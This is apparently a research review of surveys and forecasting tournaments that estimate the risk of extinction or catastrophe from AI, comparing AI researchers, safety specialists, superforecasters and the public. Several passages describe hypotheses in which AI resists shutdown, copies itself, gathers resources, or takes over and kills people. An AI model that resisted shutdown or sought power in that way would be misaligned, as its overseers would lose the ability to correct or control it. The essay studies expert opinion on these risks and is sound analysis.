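Researchers were much more hopeful than the public but about as likely to select particular harms. Both groups' top three were misinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth was worse customer service, and the researchers' was reduced social interaction.

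People can therefore expect large benefits from AI and also see large dangers in it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate study by Luye Bao and colleagues, who classed 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public.

The comparison is approximate because it compares researchers from around the world with the public of one country, though the UCL team found no substantial difference in the answers of researchers based in the UK. The figures for the public are also older, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that they now understate public worry.

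### Why 3 percent and 5 percent can both be right

AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability, while UCL asked them for one worry and so measured which worry came first. Extinction could rank low even among researchers who give it a high probability, if other problems seem more likely or more pressing to them.

Suppose ten researchers answer both surveys. The table gives each one's biggest worry, followed by two invented sets of probabilities for extinction from AI.

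| Researcher | Biggest worry | Probability, first case | Probability, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hype | 0% | 0% |
| B | Bias | 1% | 0% |
| C | Jobs | 1% | 0% |
| D | Privacy | 2% | 0% |
| E | Misinformation | 5% | 0% |
| F | Malicious use | 5% | 0% |
| G | Jobs | 5% | 0% |
| H | Malicious use | 10% | 0% |
| I | Misinformation | 15% | 0% |
| J | Extinction | 40% | 40% |

In the first case, the median is 5 percent and three of the ten researchers give at least 10 percent, but only J names extinction as the biggest worry. Researcher F sees a 5 percent chance that AI will someday kill everyone, but she is certain that criminals are using it now, so she names that as her biggest worry. In the second case, nine of the ten think extinction is impossible and the median is zero, yet the answers to the UCL question are the same as in the first. The share of people who name extinction as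 their biggest worry therefore neither confirms nor refutes a median of 5 percent.

Real researchers also answer this way. A catastrophe from badly set goals came only seventh among the scenarios AI Impacts' respondents rated, despite their median of 5 percent. In the UCL survey, 77 percent of respondents ticked misinformation when they could choose as many harms as they liked from a list, but only 8.8 percent mentioned it when they had to name one worry. For data and privacy, the figures were 65 and 4 percent, although the categories don't match exactly.

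In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged each risk, including the lowest-rated, more than 5 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Those catastrophes fall far short of extinction, but the result shows that experts can rank a risk last without considering it negligible.

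If researcher F believes her own estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, it is still odd that extinction doesn't come to mind first. With about eight billion people alive, that chance amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and it is hard to see how the harm from misinformation or ordinary crime could compare.

A commenter on the online post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that the probabilities researchers give in surveys mean very little, because researchers will supply a number if asked, but it doesn't represent a considered belief. The UCL result gives some support to this suspicion that researchers are less concerned than their answers suggest. If a large minority of them had a 10 percent chance of extinction constantly in mind, one would expect more than 3 percent to bring it up.

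But people do not generally worry in proportion to expected deaths. They worry about what is close, vivid or already happening. A smoker can be quite sure that smoking is the greatest threat to his life and still lie awake over a deadline at work. The UCL question was about worry, so the answers would reflect immediate concerns even if researchers thought another risk was deadlier. To choose between these explanations, a survey would have to ask the same researchers how probable the risk is, how they rank it against others, and what they do about it.

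### From "not the top worry" to "not worried"

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate public debate, and that researchers' concerns are broader and more ordinary than that debate suggests. They infer that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. They want policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. They also criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which in their view hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

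The evidence supports part of this. AI researchers' main worries are spread over dozens of subjects, most of them about how people use AI. Extinction is not their chief fear, though the news can give that impression.

The 3 percent figure does not show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, though Karanam draws that conclusion in the title of her article, which continues "Our survey suggests not". Her text more carefully describes the 3 percent as those *most* worried about extinction and adds that a larger group worried about control or alignment. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) omits the "most". By the same reasoning, 91 percent of researchers would be unworried about misinformation, although 77 percent ticked it on a list.

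The claim about "normal technology" is also shaky because half of the respondents thought AGI inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, and they may have meant something modest or something a century away, but a profession that considered AI an ordinary technology would probably not have split that way.

As for the advice to policymakers, how much effort a danger justifies does not depend only on whether researchers worry about it most. A government could accept every figure in the UCL survey and still reasonably spend money on preventing extinction, just as it prepares for pandemics in years when few doctors would call them their main worry.

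### How reliable the 3 percent is

Katja Grace of AI Impacts considers the UCL survey weaker than her own in most relevant ways. Writing before the 2026 paper appeared, she put the survey's response rate at 4 percent. She objected that the researchers had used an opaque process to choose whom to survey, had excluded a fifth of completed surveys, and did not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias.

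The 2026 paper addresses some of this. It describes how the team built its list and attributes the exclusions to the consent requirement, although it is surprising that about a thousand people would complete a survey without consenting to it. The response rate it reports, 7.6 percent, counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 percent of those invited finished, compared with 14 percent who reached the last question in the AI Impacts survey. Grace's figure of 4 percent counts only the responses the team analysed. By any of the three UCL figures, more than nine in ten of the invited researchers are missing from the results, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that those who replied are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

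Non-response matters less here than it would for a median probability. Existential risk would match malicious use among all the researchers invited only if those who did not reply mentioned it about three times as often as those who did. That is possible, but there is no obvious reason to expect it, since people preoccupied with extinction seem more likely than most to answer a survey about AI. The finding that few researchers put extinction first is much more reliable than the exact figure of 3.4 percent, which deserves little trust.

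The survey reflects researchers' views in the summer of 2024, however. Tech Brew pointed out within a year that it predated reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Researchers have since seen AI take over much of programming and begin to do research. In November 2026, Sandle reported a majority in favor of slowing or stopping frontier AI, which suggests that researchers' worries may have changed too.

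## Surveys of AI safety specialists and the effect of familiarity with the arguments

People who work on the dangers of advanced AI put the chance of catastrophe several times higher than AI researchers in general do. In February 2026, 59 people working on existential risk gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI Impacts' respondents. The specialists may understand arguments that most researchers have never studied, or they may have gone into the work because they already expected a disaster. Under the first explanation, other researchers should become more worried as they learn more, while under the second, the specialists' figures are little evidence of what anyone else would come to believe.

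### Rob Bensinger's survey in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI topics. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. The recipients included staff of MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four replied.

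He asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 20 percent to the first question and 30 percent to the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. One respondent answered about 2 percent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96 percent.

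These are not estimates of the probability of extinction. One respondent pointed out that a future far better than the present might count as a "yes" if it still fell drastically short of what was possible.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five of the organisations would put the first risk above 10 percent, but only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did. Answers to the second question differed by employer, with a median of 70 percent among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and 26 percent among those who named another employer. Both groups presumably knew the arguments well, so knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps MIRI attracts the most pessimistic people, or its staff influence one another.

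Another team surveyed 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. The respondents' median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. The median was only a third as high as for Bensinger's second question, although the answers should have been higher because this question covered deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that don't do what people want.

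The 2020 survey reached a wider range of organisations than Bensinger's. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the 2020 survey gave them a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which could suggest that low answers are normal. Nobody has tested how much the format mattered, but specialists may be open to the same kind of influence as the public was in Karger's experiment.

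### The Summit on Existential Security in 2026

The more recent figures come from a small gathering that the Centre for Effective Altruism ran for people who lead or shape work on existential risk. The organisers surveyed attendees beforehand and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The mean probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 34 percent, and the median was 25 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people answered 70 percent or more. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median in AI Impacts' survey.

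Respondents disagreed about what they were estimating. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another would not count a future run by AI as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of how likely this group thinks literal extinction is.

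The median respondent also gave a 50 percent chance that by 2033 AI would be able to fully automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Respondents who expected this sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The organisers then asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on the risk of humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by a misaligned AI, with an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. People who expected advanced AI after 2032 accounted for nearly all of that lean, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work.

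The group may still have feared misaligned AI, since someone can consider it the greatest danger and still think that an extra researcher would do more good on a neglected problem. The question was also ambiguous, as one critic noted online. Some respondents may have been dividing a fixed budget, while others may have wanted more of everything. The same critic complained that the organisers had chosen attendees with similar views and given them a reading list that promoted work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading it.

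Respondents could pick up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth of fourteen. In essays written for the event, attendees broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people rather than money. This group apparently thinks the main obstacle is getting governments and companies to act.

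AI safety specialists are unlikely to overstate their concern in surveys, since many of them have built careers on it. People with their skills could generally earn more by building AI, which weakens the objection that their jobs depend on the risk seeming high.

### Learning the arguments or choosing the career

Specialists could be more worried both because they know the arguments better and because worried people are more likely to enter the field. If the second reason matters most, specialists should have been unusually worried before they entered the field.

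Career choice can also lower the figures for AI researchers in general. People who think that AI may well kill everyone have a reason not to build it, so a survey of those who do build it will miss some of the most worried people. Kestin and Soares mention this possibility when they compare their audience with AI Impacts' respondents, neither of which is an unbiased sample.

In AI Impacts' 2023 sample, the median estimate was 5 percent overall and 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found in the 2022 data that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI were also more likely to see a substantial risk and to want more safety research. But worry can also lead people to think about a subject. Even if thinking caused the whole difference, it would raise the median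 only from 5 to 9 percent, far short of the summit's 25 percent. However, specialists have usually thought about the subject much more than anyone in a general sample, so this comparison may understate the effect of knowledge.

Interviews can reach researchers who had not sought out the topic. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, according to the project's website, *Interviews*. The invitation emails did not mention AI safety, which should have reduced self-selection. About three quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

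Gates presented two arguments to researchers in conversations of 40 to 60 minutes. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they would resist being switched off. Researchers were split on whether each argument was valid, and those who had already heard of AI safety were slightly more likely to accept them.

Five to six months later, 82 of the researchers answered a follow-up email. Fifty-one percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. An hour of conversation can evidently influence researchers who did not seek it out. But they were not asked whether they had become more or less worried, and there was no comparison group. The difference between the two percentages suggests that many people who change their minds go on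 working as before.

### Severin Field's two camps

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured knowledge more directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that he had attended.

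Participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety. The table shows the share who said they knew each one well or knew "a fair amount" about it.

| Idea | Meaning | Share familiar with it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% |
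| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 8% |

Twenty-one percent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" fairly well, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who didn't know the term didn't necessarily reject the idea, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

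Field found that opinions clustered into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also want advanced AI sooner. The other camp sees AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, expects it to develop self-preservation, and is more cautious about building it.

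People in the "tool" camp knew less about AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence that familiarity with the arguments increases concern is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks was 0.23, which corresponds to only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Only about 25 people were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 percent of them who thought they could always turn AI off would be about four people. Safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risk, may account for part of the pattern. Some researchers may also have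 read more about safety because they were already worried. The response rate was 10 percent, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

Opinions did not divide neatly into two camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that others overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. It is easy to agree that somebody should be concerned, as with the CAIS statement.

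The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short passages and compared their opinions before and after. The passages were Stuart Russell's argument about misaligned AI, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

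This result counts against the idea that a few pages of argument will transform researchers' opinions. It is much weaker evidence about sustained study, since participants read for under five minutes. Only 87 people continued past the passages, or about 22 for each.

### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares found a larger change. They studied a March 2026 event at Harvard that began with a talk of about 13 minutes by Soares, the president of MIRI. In the 35-minute conversation that followed, Kestin raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. The audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent.

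Respondents chose from seven bands, the middle three each 20 points wide, so the median's move up by one band makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 did not change their answer.

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
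| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| All, including one with no familiarity | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. This would be expected if learning the arguments raises estimates, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people and may be due to chance.

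Prior familiarity with the arguments had no significant relationship with the estimates people gave before the talk. If learning the arguments raised estimates permanently, people who already knew them should have given higher ones. One possible explanation is that the effect of hearing the arguments fades. Another is that self-selection hid a real difference between newcomers and people who knew the arguments. People who know little about the subject may attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only if they already find the title plausible, while people who know a lot may attend out of professional interest.

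The study had no control group that attended a different talk or answered the questions twice without hearing one. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also give the answer they think the speaker wants, even anonymously. The study did not question participants again later, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

### Why people who know the arguments still disagree

People who know the arguments well can still disagree about the risk. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy have both debated the subject for years, yet LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe below 1 percent and Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent.

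In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They used several language models to break each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and to compare optimists' arguments about existential risk with pessimists'. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides agreed on everything else.

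About 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, and 26 percent were about predictions. Present facts made up 39 percent of the premises but only 19 percent of the root disagreements. Another 11 percent of the disagreements were about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to keep pace, while Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and the first failure to leave no chance to try again.

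The wider debate had much the same two camps as Field's survey. Optimists tended to treat AI as something people design and can therefore control, while pessimists tended to expect it to have abilities and goals that its makers did not foresee.

If this is right, teaching researchers the vocabulary of AI safety would remove only some of the disagreement, because much of it concerns how systems that don't yet exist will behave. Worried specialists and sceptical forecasters also barely changed their estimates after months of structured debate. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasons people give in public may differ from those that convinced them. Language models also did most of the sorting, although two people checked the arguments extracted for thirty speakers.

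### An experiment to separate the explanations

On current evidence, learning the arguments probably leads some people, especially newcomers, to raise their estimates of extinction risk, but the tendency of already worried people to choose careers in AI safety probably explains much of the gap between specialists and other researchers. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

A better experiment would recruit AI researchers without telling them the topic, as Gates did, and randomly assign them to read the best arguments that AI could cause extinction, the best replies to those arguments, or an unrelated text of the same length. The researchers would estimate the probability of extinction from AI before reading, soon afterwards and again months later. The experiment needs the group that reads the replies because a rise in estimates after one-sided reading could show only that the author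 was persuasive. If estimates rose after the arguments and fell just as far after the replies, knowledge of both sides would not explain the specialists' higher figures.

The experiment would need far more people than Field's. Suppose that answers varied as widely as they did at the summit, with a standard deviation, a measure of their spread, of 24 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, each group would need roughly this many people:

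16 × (24 ÷ 5)² ≈ 370

Comparing each person's answers before and after they read the arguments would reduce the number of respondents needed. Even without this, the number is feasible, since 1,321 researchers answered the basic extinction question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

Experiments in which people read the arguments can't show who chooses to work on AI safety. To find out, researchers would have to ask students about the risk when they begin studying machine learning and follow them into their careers. If the future safety researchers gave a median of 25 percent at the start and their classmates gave 5 percent, career choice would explain most of the gap between specialists and other researchers. If both groups started at 5 percent and only the future specialists' estimates rose, something they learned, or the colleagues they learned it from, must have changed their minds.

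## Forecasting tournaments: experts against superforecasters

If AI safety attracts people who are already worried, specialists' estimates may partly reflect who enters the field. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, and most have no career in AI safety. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for both groups and offered money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The two groups still disagree about whose estimate is closer to the truth.

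### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. FRI's own summary, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI risk?* (2023), reverses these totals, which is inconsistent with its count of 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about AI. About 30 AI experts also answered them.

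Participants first made forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). They then discussed the 59 questions online in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined teams debated the questions and made new forecasts. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

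Forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because nobody will know the answers for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. For questions that went beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher the closer these predictions came to the others' actual estimates. The hope is that participants can best predict what careful people will conclude by studying the question carefully themselves. FRI also gave prizes for good written explanations.

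Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for accurately predicting other people's views, whether or not those views are right. A participant who believes the risk is 10 percent but correctly predicts that superforecasters will say about 0.4 percent gets a high score. Her own estimate does not affect her score.

### What the two groups predicted

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The figures for all causes come from FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

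| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

None of these questions covered disempowerment, which AI Impacts' median of 5 percent includes. The tournament's AI experts may therefore have been about as worried as AI researchers in general.

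Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity and AI a 2.13 percent chance, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill practically everyone. Superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how vulnerable the world is to catastrophes in general.

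After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median probability of human extinction by 2100 of 1 percent. Without that assumption, the same people had given 0.225 percent for extinction from AI, so FRI concluded that they had more than quadrupled their estimate. However, the new question covered extinction from any cause, which superforecasters had already put at 1 percent. Assuming AGI may therefore have raised their estimates much less than FRI concluded.

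### Why months of argument changed so little

The teams argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a practical way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. The more worried participants replied that people would hand these systems over to AI because it would run them more efficiently. They suggested that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains, and that it might need to succeed only once.

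The difficulty of reaching remote villages is a good reason to doubt literal extinction, but it has little bearing on whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity, since most people live in places that are easy to reach. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and still nearly six times theirs for such a catastrophe. Most of the disagreement must therefore have had another cause.

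Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially when no result would soon prove them wrong. They found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. But even without this bias, someone who expects the danger to come from later, more capable systems would give moderate short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

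The tournament's format may not have helped. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one participant said they typically waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten most of the details by then. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames." Another commenter noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. A sample of experts with fewer members of that movement would probably have given a lower median estimate.

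### A search for the source of the disagreement

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time for each question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

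Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left humanity with fewer than a million people or a tiny economy for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They expected this attention to lead people to do more about the risk.

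Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The team then looked for short-term "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. How much a crux can be expected to change someone's mind depends both on the size of the change and on how likely it is. Take a worried participant who puts the risk at 25 percent. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the answer to some question will be yes, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 percent. A no would raise it to 29.7 percent. The average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal her present one:

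0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

At least half the people in each group had a question roughly this informative, but the questions usually differed between the groups. The worried participants mostly wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power in harmful ways or help create lethal technologies.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent. On average, however, the team expected the answer to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

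The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work. The sceptics thought there was a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within a thousand years, and the worried group thought the chance was 40 percent. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

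The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, took this to mean that both views call for many of the same precautions, but with different urgency. That difference matters a great deal, because someone who expects four more centuries of human control can reasonably leave most of the work to later generations, who will know far more about the AI systems involved.

The sceptics and the worried group based their forecasts on different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated.

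Even so, many sceptics found their own figures alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. So people with very low estimates can apparently still think the world is doing too little.

### The accuracy check in 2025

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI compared the 2022 forecasts with the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, which were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts.

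| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

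The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. The experts' median forecast for the price of clean hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture nearly twice as much carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and the actual amount was a small fraction of either forecast. On these questions, superforecasters expected less change than experts did, which made their forecasts less accurate for AI but more accurate for climate technology.

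Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

People who forecast the short-term questions well gave about the same estimates of long-term risk as people who forecast them badly, with all correlations close to zero. This disappointed FRI, which had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimates to trust.

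Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, had seemed to support the sceptics, because the best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts in the top fifth by this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24 percent, but it came from just five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts overall because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups were equally good at predicting the experts. FRI points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply know what their colleagues think.

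### The expert panel in 2026

In June 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which many of the same people answer regular surveys about AI over several years. At its launch, the panel had more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and employees of AI companies. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. FRI weighted the public's answers to match the US population, although most of these members of the public had been especially engaged participants in earlier research.

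The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians for how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

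| Experts' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall 5 percent is less than half of the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 for nearly the same event. The 2022 figure came from about 30 AI specialists, while the newer panel is ten times as large and includes many economists and policy specialists, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried. The 2022 figure may have been high because so many of that tournament's experts had links with effective altruism.

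In its highlights, FRI compared all three groups only on a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. Superforecasters therefore don't dismiss the dangers of AI in general. The public gave the lowest estimate, despite the worry it expresses in polls.

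Some panellists who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first, so their low estimates depend partly on action that governments have yet to take. If governments did nothing because the estimates were low, the estimates would no longer be right. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

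The eighth wave, a month earlier, suggests that superforecasters are catching up with experts in how large an effect they expect AI to have on society. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from people who took part in both the first and eighth waves. They rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

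Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive can therefore no longer explain much of any difference between their forecasts of catastrophe. FRI planned to devote the tenth wave to the benefits of AI. In September 2026 it was still using the ninth as its measure of expert opinion on catastrophe.

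### Whose estimates deserve more trust

Superforecasters have shown on hundreds of questions, mostly about politics and economics, that they can weigh evidence without being swayed by a compelling story. They also have less at stake than people who have built careers on AI or its dangers. An expert on neural networks may not know much about how governments and armies would respond to a hostile AI, which matters just as much to whether humanity would survive.

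But the superforecasters' record covers questions that were settled within about two years. Forecasters can base many political predictions on past cases, such as how often sitting presidents win re-election, but they have no past cases of human extinction. Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. People may also be unable to judge extinction risk precisely enough to distinguish 0.38 percent from 3 percent.

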